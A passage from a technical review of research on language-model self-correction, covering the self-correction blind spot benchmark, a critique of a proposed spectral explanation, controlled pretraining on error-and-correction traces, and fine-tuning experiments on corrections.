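|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Same error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the model's reply, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |

So on these errors, the models usually had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it. It is less clear whether they failed because they took the error for their own. After "The answer is 3.", a model is most likely to end its reply, whereas a user's message always requires a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the statement from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding "Wait" changes both the tone and the length of the reply, because it forces the model to keep writing and makes a correction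 a natural continuation.

An experiment on the models' internal states suggests that the position of the error itself matters. Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's internal states in the two conditions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. A moderate adjustment raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random adjustment of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the internal states in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

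Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. That is a concern because, in the 2023 results, prompts that hinted at a problem spoiled many right answers. A developer who added "Wait" to every reply would need to know how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. The reported results don't measure honesty either. The grading instructions covered whether the model admitted the mistake, but the results include only whether it reached the right answer.

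### Errors that models really made

Half of the test places errors in the model's reply, but the model made none of them itself. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The blind-spot formula is useless here because $A_{\text{own}}$ is zero by construction, but Tsui could still measure how many errors a model corrects when someone else appears to have made them.

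Models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own errors, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9% of its own errors in one collection of mathematics problems, compared with 65.2% of the errors GPT-4.1 had inserted into grade-school problems. The first collection is harder, which explains part of the gap, but leaving out its two most difficult sources raised the 9.9% rate only to 12.4%.

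Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Changing the apparent author still left around 90% of the real errors in place. The small models may not have known enough to correct them, or the same misunderstanding that produced an error may have made it look right on review. In either case, the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how often a model could correct its own mistakes if it looked at them in the right way.

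### Correction words and reasoning models

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, noting that words like "Wait" are nearly absent from general-purpose fine-tuning sets. Even at the 99th percentile, examples contained only one or two such words. The tested models also produced 179.5% more of these words on the grade-school problems when the error came from the user than when it was in their own reply.

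This is suggestive, but the datasets are public, and companies such as Meta and Alibaba trained their models on their own data. One small set of reasoning examples in the same count also had a median of zero, so even a dataset meant for reasoning can score low on this measure.

Models trained to write long chains of reasoning, many of them with reinforcement learning, had a small or even negative blind spot. Adding "Wait" brought two ordinary models almost level with their reasoning counterparts when the error was in the model's own reply. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time without "Wait" and 90.2% with it, compared with 90.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Phi-4 went from 32.5% to 70.1%, compared with 70.7% for its reasoning version.

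Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be necessary to shrink the blind spot. DeepSeek also fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning texts that contained corrections, and their blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average than those of the comparison models. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on just 5,306 such texts, over 98% of them about subjects other than mathematics, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

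Most of the improvement in the ratio came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own reply. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy in that condition rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The ratio also shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting the user, with accuracy falling from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. A small ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a model corrects errors well. One of DeepSeek's fine-tuned models had a blind spot of only 0.5% on the harder problems but solved fewer than half of them in either condition.

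The Qwen3 models complicate the explanation based on training data. They can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, in a thinking mode that uses the same parameters. Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time when answering directly and 89.4% of the time in thinking mode. The model had learned to correct errors but rarely did so when answering directly. A developer who adds corrections to the training data therefore can't assume that the model will correct its errors in every mode.

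### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal account of the blind spot. They write $h_t$ for the model's internal state at token $t$ and assume that each state equals the previous one plus an update. The matrix $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ then describes how a small change in one state alters the next, and the product

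$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t$$

describes how a change at the start alters the state $T$ tokens later. Let $\rho$ be the spectral radius of $F_T$, meaning the absolute value of its largest eigenvalue. If $\rho$ is below 1, applying $F_T$ again and again makes any change die away. Petrova and Vejsiu say that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \ge 1$, because the model's own error then persists or grows until the wrong continuation looks at least as likely as the right one.

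They go on to claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers self-correction exactly when

$$\kappa > \kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the word changes the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The account's first assumption, that the states of successive tokens form a simple chain, does not fit the transformer, the architecture behind these models. In a transformer, each layer adds an update to the previous layer's state for the same token. Later tokens depend on earlier ones through the attention mechanism and the text the model has written.

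The proof also assumes a difference between the two kinds of error, representing the user's error as text in the prompt and the model's as a disturbance of its internal state. Tsui's benchmark, however, was designed to remove that difference. It inserts both errors as text, and the model processes them in the same way except for the marker that shows whose turn it is.

Even if the chain existed, the spectral radius would be the wrong quantity to look at. It describes what happens when the same matrix acts many times, but an error passes through $F_T$ only once. The matrix

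$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a spectral radius of 0, yet a single application turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0), which is ten times as long. Nor does a fading disturbance imply a correction. If the effect of an error on the internal state disappears, the model might just as well have lost the information it needed to notice the error.

Petrova and Vejsiu's theorem about "Wait" reverses the inequality derived in its proof, $\kappa < \kappa^{*}$. The threshold $\kappa^{*}$ is also zero or negative when $\rho \ge 1$, the range where their theory predicts a blind spot, and they themselves call it vacuous there. They reproduce the effect of "Wait" by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, but according to their first theorem, there is no blind spot to reduce at that value.

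Their experiments don't adequately support the theory. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four language models before any intervention, but the individual figures are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The 64.5% equals Tsui's average for 14 models, and the 6.9% they report for "Wait" is what remains of that average after an 89.3% reduction. The theory also predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not how large it is, so the close numerical match they report comes from fitting a line to the measurements. For now, the blind spot has no convincing mathematical explanation.

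### What the tests leave open about training

Prompting tests can show what a finished model does, but not which training data caused it. Two released models usually differ in size, pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning, and developers publish few details about these. DeepSeek V3.1 may have done well on revision because its data contained many corrections, because it was better at the underlying problems, or because its developers had rewarded correct final answers.

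Tsui's experiment comes closer to a causal test because it fine-tunes one model on a known set of examples. But those examples also differ from ordinary fine-tuning data in length and style, and the model had already been trained on text that nobody had checked for corrections. To isolate the effect of corrections, an experimenter has to control the training data from the start and train otherwise identical models with and without them.

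## Controlled pretraining: errors and corrections inserted in synthetic mathematics

In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on school-style mathematics problems, some with only clean solutions and others with solutions that included errors followed by corrections. A program generated every problem, solution and error, so the researchers knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

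### Problems with a known order of steps

The problems come from iGSM, a program that generates word problems like those in grade-school math. Each problem states how some quantities, such as the number of film studios in a school or backpacks in a studio, depend on others, and asks for one of them. A quantity is ready once every quantity it depends on has been calculated. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22. This keeps the arithmetic easy, and the difficulty lies in finding an order in which the quantities can be calculated.

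Each step names a quantity and then computes it. The most common mistake of models trained on these problems is to name a quantity that can't be computed yet. To make a trace, the program inserts such a name before a step and follows it with a special token, BACK. The table shows one problem, with its wording shortened and two of these mistakes inserted.

| Clean example | Error-correction trace |
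|---|---|
| School daypacks per dance studio: a = 17 | School daypacks per dance studio: a = 17 |
| | School daypacks per film studio: BACK |
| Messenger backpacks per film studio: b = 13 | Messenger backpacks per film studio: b = 13 |
| | Backpacks at Central High: BACK |
| Film studios at Central High: c = a + b = 7 | Film studios at Central High: c = a + b = 7 |
| School daypacks per film studio: d = 12 + b + c = 9 | School daypacks per film studio: d = 12 + b + c = 9 |
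| Backpacks per film studio: e = d + b = 22 | Backpacks per film studio: e = d + b = 22 |
| Backpacks at Central High: f = c × e = 16 | Backpacks at Central High: f = c × e = 16 |

The error rate $r$ is the probability that the program inserts a false start before a given step. After each false start it draws again, so a step can have several, and the average number per step is

$$r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

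That is one false start for every four steps at a rate of 0.2, and one per step at 0.5.

These errors are chosen at random rather than made by the model, but they are the same type as the model's own most common mistake. They are also mild, because BACK follows immediately, before the model has calculated anything from the wrong quantity.

All the models were small 12-layer versions of GPT-2. At each difficulty level, they were trained on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion for medium problems and 52 billion for hard ones. Traces are longer than clean examples, so the models trained on traces were trained on fewer problems. Ye and colleagues also used training settings tuned for clean examples. The equal token counts and the settings both favour the clean examples. The training problems needed at most 15 operations (medium) or 21 (hard), while the hardest test problems needed 23 (medium)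 or 32 (hard). A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

### More errors in training, fewer in use

Accuracy on the hardest test problems rose with the rate of errors inserted in the training data. The table gives Ye and colleagues' results, in percent, for problems with the question after the description and for problems with the question before it.

| Error rate | Medium, question last | Medium, question first | Hard, question last | Hard, question first |
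|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean examples) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| 0.5, errors masked | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

Each figure is the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating text, which slightly inflates every row. With 4,096 test problems per figure, chance accounts for less than a point either way, so the gains of 8 to 17 points at a rate of 0.5 are too large to be due to chance.

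Masking the false starts made little difference. At a rate of 0.5, it added one or two points in three columns and took one off in the fourth, so leaving the errors unmasked did little to teach the model to make mistakes here. Ye and colleagues explain this by how the probability is spread over possible next steps. Suppose two quantities are ready at some point and eight are not. Even if half of the training examples contain a false start there, each correct name has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. A model that picks the most likely continuation will still write a correct step.

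The results also fit the theory of compounding errors, which predicts larger benefits on longer problems. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on clean examples scored above 99%. Beyond the lengths seen in training, training with errors inserted at a rate of 0.5 added 6.3 points at 20 operations, 8.1 at 21, 12.1 at 22 and 16.2 at 23 (medium problems, question first). But the share of failures it eliminated fell slightly, from 83% to 75%. Longer problems give the model more chances to fail, and training on corrections seems to have removed a roughly constant share of those failures.

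### Corrections or better first drafts?

Training on traces with corrected errors could help a model correct more errors or make fewer. Ye and colleagues counted how often their models wrote BACK in correct solutions. Models trained at an error rate of 0.2 averaged fewer than 0.3 uses per problem, even on long problems. If they had made false starts at the rate in their training data, they would have produced about four in a 16-step solution. The models therefore mostly wrote correct steps on the first try. Their solutions also contained no more unnecessary calculations than those of models trained on clean examples.

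On the hardest medium problems with the question last, inserting errors at a rate of 0.2 raised accuracy by 14 points. The model solved about 92 of every 100 problems, with fewer than 28 retries among them. If half of those retries each saved a different solution, they would explain the whole gain, so the count doesn't show that the traces taught little besides better first drafts. An experimenter could test this by preventing the model from writing BACK and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

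Some of the benefit probably does come from better first attempts. Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler way of making traces, in which the program inserts the name of a later step without checking whether that quantity can be computed yet. Some of these "errors" are therefore valid steps. At a rate of 0.2, accuracy still reached 91.0%, almost the same as with genuine errors. They suggest that this data helps the model avoid errors by discouraging it from skipping steps. At a rate of 0.5, however, accuracy fell to 61.1%, far below the 77.7% for clean examples.

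More direct evidence comes from biology. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, trained models to read measurements of a peptide, a short protein, and write out its amino acids. Each error inserted in the training sequences was a wrong amino acid, followed by a "reflect" token and then the right one. The wrong amino acid was excluded from the loss. With errors in 90% of the training sequences, the share of peptides predicted entirely correctly rose from 52% to 60%, averaged over nine species. But only 4.5% of the outputs contained the "reflect" token, and only 12.7% of its uses fixed an error. Corrections could therefore have repaired at most about 0.6% of the peptides, so nearly all the gain must have come from better first attempts.

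Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to reduced overfitting. The inserted errors changed from batch to batch, which made the training sequences harder to memorize. That explanation doesn't apply to the mathematics experiment, where the models trained on newly generated problems throughout.

In a maze, a model's success can depend on whether it recovers from a wrong turn. The blog post *Training on Mistakes Improves Problem Solving Performance* (2024) describes an experiment with a 10-million-parameter model and mazes up to nine tiles wide. One version was trained on shortest paths, and the other on paths that took a wrong turn at 20% of junctions and immediately turned back. On 2,000 test mazes, the version trained on mistakes did better by 2% to 5%, and it did better at every model size tried. At one junction the post examines, both versions gave the right move a probability of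 about 70%. After a wrong move, the version trained on mistakes turned back, while the other gave a high probability to going forward. This is a single case, and the scoring didn't penalize detours, so the extra moves may also have helped by giving the model more computation.

### Learning from whole searches

Other researchers have trained models on the full record of a search, including long stretches that lead nowhere. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) used Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. A model trained on search records, only 285,000 of which reached a correct solution, did better than one trained on 500,000 optimal solutions. In *Beyond A\** (2024), models that planned routes through mazes also did better when trained on search records than on solutions alone, especially with 100,000 training examples or fewer.

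Neither comparison isolates the effect of errors as well as Ye and colleagues' does. The maze models trained only on solutions wrote sequences about a tenth as long as the other models did, so the others had far more text to learn from and used far more computation at each attempt. A search record also demonstrates a method for finding the solution, which may not be apparent from the solution alone.

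However, repeated clean attempts can be better than learned backtracking when something outside the model can recognize a right answer. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model trained on direct solutions solved most of 200 test problems within ten attempts. A model trained on search records explored many more wrong paths because it closely imitated the inefficient search that had produced its training data. The comparison counts each failed attempt by the direct model as one mistake and stops at the first success. This method only works if each answer can be checked from outside the model.

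### Detecting a wrong step and finding the right one

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model trained only on clean examples could detect wrong steps. They froze the model and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to predict whether a quantity the model had just named was ready. The probe was right 99% of the time across all the quantities in a problem. It flagged about 60% of the model's own mistakes.

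The gap between these figures makes sense, because the model's own mistakes occur in cases it has already misjudged. Ye and colleagues think that the model's internal state improves once it has written a quantity's name, because it then has to process only that quantity instead of many at once.

The original probe had few trainable parameters but used half as many tokens as the model's pretraining on medium problems. A version with more parameters needed only 0.25% as many and was just as accurate, so detection can be trained with little data.

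Researchers have found similar signals in other models. Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025), in *RetrySQL*, probed a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model that had not been specially trained on corrections. The probe recognized misplaced steps in plans for database queries with a balanced accuracy of 82%, where guessing would give 50%. A program had moved these steps, so the result is weak evidence of how well a probe would recognize the model's own errors. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) found that wrong strings form a few clusters in the internal states of a model trained on synthetic data. In the maze model, a linear probe couldn't find mistaken moves, but a slightly more complex one could.

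Detecting a wrong step didn't help the model much in finding the right one. Ye and colleagues took the model trained on clean examples, deleted each step that the probe flagged, and let the model try again. The table compares this with other methods on the hardest medium problems, with the question placed last. Beam search keeps several partial solutions and continues the most probable ones.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
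|---|---|
| Clean examples only | 77.7 |
| Clean examples, beam search with 32 partial solutions | 79.1 |
| Clean examples, up to 10 retries after a flag from the probe | 80.1 |
| Clean examples, up to 10 retries with a perfect detector | 85.1 |
| Clean examples, up to 50 retries with a perfect detector | 87.0 |
| Traces at a rate of 0.5, errors masked | 94.8 |

Even with a perfect detector, retrying closed only about half the gap between training on clean examples and training on traces. Each retry starts from the same text as before, so only chance can produce a different result. A model trained on traces can use its false start, which remains in the text, to choose another step. But the last row also includes any improvement in first attempts, so the remaining eight points don't measure correction alone.

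Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on a very small scale. They inserted the "reflect" token by hand at the right place in ten peptides where their model had missed an error, and the model then corrected two of the ten.

### Adding corrections after pretraining

Developers often start from a finished model and fine-tune it, so it matters whether traces still work at that stage. A common low-cost method is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it:

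$$W' = W + UV.$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and columns and the rank is 8, then $U$ is 768 × 8 and $V$ is 8 × 768. Training adjusts 12,288 numbers and leaves the 589,824 in $W$ unchanged.

Ye and colleagues used LoRA to train models, already pretrained on clean examples, on traces with an error rate of 0.2. On the hardest medium problems with the question last, accuracy was 77.7% before LoRA. The smallest LoRA additions lowered it to 63.3%, or to 74.3% when the loss excluded the false starts. The best raised it only to 79.3%, and the best LoRA result that Ye and colleagues report in any configuration is about 83%. Training all the weights on the traces raised accuracy to 88.3%, close to the 91.6% from pretraining on the traces from the start, but needed as many tokens as the original pretraining.

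They conclude that a model trained on clean examples learns to detect errors with almost no extra training, but that learning to correct them requires large changes to its weights. They therefore recommend including traces in pretraining rather than leaving them to fine-tuning. The evidence for the claim about detection is good. The claim about correction rests on a more limited test, because the LoRA runs changed only the embedding and two kinds of matrix in the attention layers. Correction might depend on the layers that stayed frozen.

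Raczkowska and colleagues found a similar pattern with their coding model. They continued its pretraining on 9,135 database questions with either clean plans or traces, which were plans containing misplaced steps followed by corrections. Accuracy on test queries was 54.7% with clean plans and 58.7% with traces at an error rate of 0.2. But on queries marked as challenging, traces led to lower accuracy than clean plans at three of the five error rates tested. LoRA on traces reached 50.1% at best, but they did not run LoRA on clean plans, so the low score may reflect LoRA's limits on this task rather than a problem with traces.

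They also argue that their model learned to correct itself, citing its lower confidence before the BACK token than after it. A model that only imitated the inserted errors would show the same pattern, because randomly chosen wrong steps are unpredictable.

The self-correction training in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* also used LoRA, which may partly explain why the model tried to correct itself more often but had no higher success rate. Two other possible reasons, suggested in the paper, are that the training taught only the outward behaviour and that continued steering of the model's activations limited the quality of what it wrote after a correction.

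In Tsui's experiment, fine-tuning on about 5,000 reasoning texts greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B's ability to recover from planted errors. This seems to contradict the advice against fine-tuning, but Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text that probably contained some corrections, whereas Ye and colleagues' model had never been trained on any. Fine-tuning may have made Llama use an ability it already had.

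### What ordinary text already teaches

If that is right, some ability to correct errors should appear during ordinary pretraining. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI tested 40 published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint a faulty line of reasoning followed by "Wait," and had it continue from there. The tests covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, with 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset.

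The model corrected at least one error in 231 of the 240 combinations when the faulty reasoning came from another source, and in 154 when it had produced the reasoning itself. Correcting one error is a lenient standard. The tests of the model's own errors were also harder by design, because they included only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong.

More pretraining more reliably helped models flag their own errors than fix them. On grade-school mathematics, the logarithm of training compute had a correlation of 0.75 with how often a model explicitly pointed out a problem in its own reasoning, and 0.26 with how often it then reached the right answer. For errors from another source, both correlations were 0.84. On a task of working out a program's input from its output, models began to flag their own mistakes well before they could correct them.

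This result agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that detecting errors is easier than correcting them, and extends it to models trained on natural text. It also weakens the argument that ordinary text contains too few corrections to teach the skill. But as in Tsui's benchmark, every test item contained an error, so the gains may partly reflect a growing tendency to express doubt. And since all the checkpoints were trained on similar text, we can't tell from the study which documents produced the gains.

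### What the synthetic problems leave out

The mathematics experiment is clear partly because its problems are simple. The solutions follow a fixed template, and the problem text is always enough to determine whether a quantity is ready to be computed. A model that misremembers a historical date has nothing comparable to check against, and people may disagree about whether an essay or a piece of advice contains an error. Ye and colleagues also removed arithmetic and common-sense mistakes, and they placed every correction directly after its error. In real work, a mistake may be noticed only after many later steps have relied on it.

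Success on such narrow tasks is also weak evidence of general ability. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes a 4-million-parameter model that learned to check its own steps and then solved Sudoku puzzles as well as OpenAI's o3-mini.

The main limitation of these experiments for studying honesty is that the models don't tell anyone they were wrong. BACK is only an instruction to try another step. In the database and peptide systems, software deletes the corrections before a user sees the output. The mathematics models retried most on problems they went on to get wrong, so frequent retries could be a warning sign. But nobody asked these models whether their answers were right, and their training data contained no solutions that ended by admitting failure.

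## Supervised fine-tuning on errors and their corrections

Pretraining a model just to add corrections to its data is too expensive for most developers, so they usually fine-tune a finished model on traces that contain errors and their corrections. The first results showed only that answers became more accurate. Later experiments that measured self-correction separately found little of it.

### Early gains in accuracy

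*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) collected wrong solutions from several models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then identified the faulty step in each, explained the error and completed the solution correctly. In a trial run, the researchers judged 4 of 50 corrections to be poor. They fine-tuned five models on a mixture of clean examples and these corrections. In the correction examples, the model was given the wrong solution as context and trained to produce the correction.

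Adding corrections to the clean examples raised LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy from 81.4% to 83.5% on grade-school mathematics and from 23.6% to 25.0% on competition problems. All five models improved on all five tests. When both training sets had the same number of tokens, the 70B model's gain on grade-school problems was 1.4 points, or about 18 of 1,319 problems. A single difference of that size could be chance, but the pattern across models makes a small real gain likely.

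At test time, the models answered each question once and wrote no corrections, so the experiment shows higher first-attempt accuracy but does not show whether the models could find or fix an error.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured first answers and later corrections separately. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on long reasoning texts in which a stronger model reached an answer and then kept checking it. Some training sets cut the texts off at the first appearance of an answer, and others as late as the sixth. Each set contained 28 million tokens. Models trained on the longest texts scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and what the models wrote afterwards accounted for 0.3.

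In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the number of corrections directly. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one text in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed a right answer. They built five training sets that mixed the two kinds of text in different proportions. The table shows, in percent, how often the fine-tuned models' reasoning went from a wrong answer to a right one, and the models' final accuracy.

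| Training texts with a correction | Llama: wrong answers repaired | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: wrong answers repaired | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 44.1 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 4.6 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 43.1 |
| 75 | 5.0 | 25.6 | 4.3 | 44.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 3.6 | 44.1 |

Including more corrections in the training data made no visible difference. Fine-tuning on the long reasoning texts raised scores from 7.9% for Llama and 35.3% for Qwen, but texts that only confirmed a right answer helped just as much.

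This seems to conflict with Tsui's experiment, in which fine-tuning on similar texts taught Llama-3.1-8B to recover from 36% of the errors planted in solutions to grade-school problems. Kang and colleagues used harder problems, which explains part of the difference. They also counted errors the model had made itself, and other fine-tuning experiments suggest this matters a good deal.

### Training on a model's stored mistakes

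Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer competition mathematics problems and then revise its answers, and they built two kinds of training set from the results. The first followed STaR, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful outputs, and contained only cases in which the model had revised a wrong answer into a right one. The second, which they call Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with right ones that weren't necessarily revisions of them. They ran three rounds of STaR and one of Pair-SFT.

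Neither set included cases where the first answer was already right, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a version of each with pairs of right answers added. The table gives the results on 500 test problems, in percent.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net correction gain | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
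| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Plain STaR made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding pairs in which both answers were right solved that problem, but the model then corrected only about half as many wrong answers.

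Pair-SFT improved the net correction gain by 13 points, of which 12.2 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 0.8 from repairing more wrong ones. Out of 500 problems, the untrained model repaired 23 answers and spoiled 79, while the Pair-SFT model repaired 27 and spoiled 18. The four extra repairs could easily be due to chance.

The last row is the clearest case of behaviour collapse. The model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. It still had the highest second-attempt accuracy in the table, so a developer choosing among these models by that measure would have picked it.

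Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the text changed between first and second attempts, using edit distance relative to length. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, whereas the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

Another test shows why the repairs didn't improve. As Pair-SFT training went on, the researchers had the model correct both stored first attempts from the original model and fresh ones it had just written. It got better at correcting the stored attempts, with a slight gain even on problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting the fresh ones. Training had changed the model, so the stored errors no longer resembled its own. First-attempt accuracy had barely moved, so the change must have been in which problems the model got wrong or in what its wrong solutions looked like.

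The same thing happened with code. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But its net correction gain on its own programs fell from +3.0 to −1.8 points on the HumanEval benchmark. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall amounts to about eight programs and may be partly chance. Still, the improvement in repairing PaLM 2's code showed no sign of carrying over to Gemini's own.

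### Planted errors that look like real ones

If stored errors stop resembling the model's own, a developer could try to plant errors that are more like the model's. Wu and colleagues did this on two tasks simple enough for a program to check every step. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku, in which each step had to fill a cell that had only one possible number left.

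Two versions of each model (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B) were fine-tuned for each task. The first was trained only on clean examples. In the second version's training data, 20% of the examples contained one to four planted errors, each masked and followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

Wu and colleagues based the planted errors on mistakes made by models trained on clean examples. In multiplication, half of the errors planted in additions were wrong carries, and most of the others changed one or two digits. In Sudoku, half of the false moves broke the rules and half filled a cell too early. To check the match for multiplication, they took 100 solutions with real errors and generated 10,000 planted errors at the point of the real error in each. The planted errors included the exact false step in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.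 They report no such check for Sudoku.

Despite this close match, the planted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. Qwen had little room to improve because its version trained on clean examples already scored 92%, but Llama had plenty, since its version scored only 2%. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma.

To test correction directly, the researchers cut off a solution right after its first error and had the model trained on planted errors continue it. They counted an error as recognized if the next line was the remark, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

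| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognized | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognized | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognized | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99 | 40 |

The "real" errors came from the version trained on clean examples, so even these weren't strictly the tested model's own. But both versions started from the same model and were trained on mostly the same kind of data, so their errors were probably similar.

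Sometimes the model flagged an error and then wrote the same false step again. Wu and colleagues say that this almost always happens when a model flags an error without fixing it, but their figures for Qwen on multiplication suggest a lower rate. Out of 100 real errors, Qwen flagged 78 and fixed 40, so it flagged 38 without fixing them. It repeated the original error in a quarter of the 60 unfixed cases, or about 15, so it did this for at most about 15 of the 38 errors it flagged but didn't fix, which is fewer than half.

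One explanation is that a planted error can be easier to catch than a real one, even when the two match token for token. Suppose a program writes 106252 where the model would have written 96252. The false number conflicts with the model's own calculation, and the model can learn to react to that conflict. When the model itself writes 106252, its own calculation produced the number, and a second calculation is likely to give the same result. This would explain both the missed errors and the repeated ones. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model still treats the false step as the most likely one after flagging it. Adding randomness to the model's choice of tokens didn't change the overall pattern, and giving the correction more weight in the loss didn't help Qwen on multiplication.

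Qwen missed 92% of the real errors in Sudoku, even though a glance at the row, column and box is enough to catch an illegal move. The difficulty of checking therefore can't fully explain the missed errors. This difficulty was the first suspected cause in multiplication, where checking a step takes about as much work as doing it.

The low recognition rate also makes it hard to attribute Qwen's gain of about 10 points on Sudoku to correction. Even if the version trained on clean examples had failed every puzzle, correcting 8% of those failures would have added only 8 points. The model may have caught some errors later in the solution, which this test didn't count, but it seems more likely that the gain came from making fewer errors in the first place.

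### Corrections of errors sampled from the model

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, sampled wrong solutions from the models they were about to train, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the Qwen model then wrote the correction using that instruction and a worked solution. The researchers kept only corrections that reached the right answer and made sense without the worked solution.

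They used these corrections to replace 25%, 50% or 100% of the updates in another training method. The larger the share, the better the model predicted corrections it had not seen. But all three versions did worse than the version trained without corrections when they had to continue from an error by themselves. Training on corrections alone also lowered average accuracy on five competition benchmarks, by 7.25 points for the 4B model and 2.42 points for the 8B model, compared with the same models without this training.

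This small pilot tested recovery on only 25 questions for one model and 20 for the other. The models already solved 86% to 92% of them before fine-tuning, which left little room for improvement. The pilot does show that a model can become better at predicting corrections without becoming better at making them.

Supervised fine-tuning also did little to improve self-correction in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026). Before training, Olmo-3-7B corrected about 29% of its wrong answers to a set of science questions on the next attempt, and it corrected about as many after supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation, which trains a model to match what it writes when it has more information in its context, raised the figure to about 51%. These results are for the training problems, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to new ones.

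### More restarts without better retries

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested correction outside mathematics using activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal states at every token. The direction represented a topic unrelated to the question and pulled the model's answer towards that topic.

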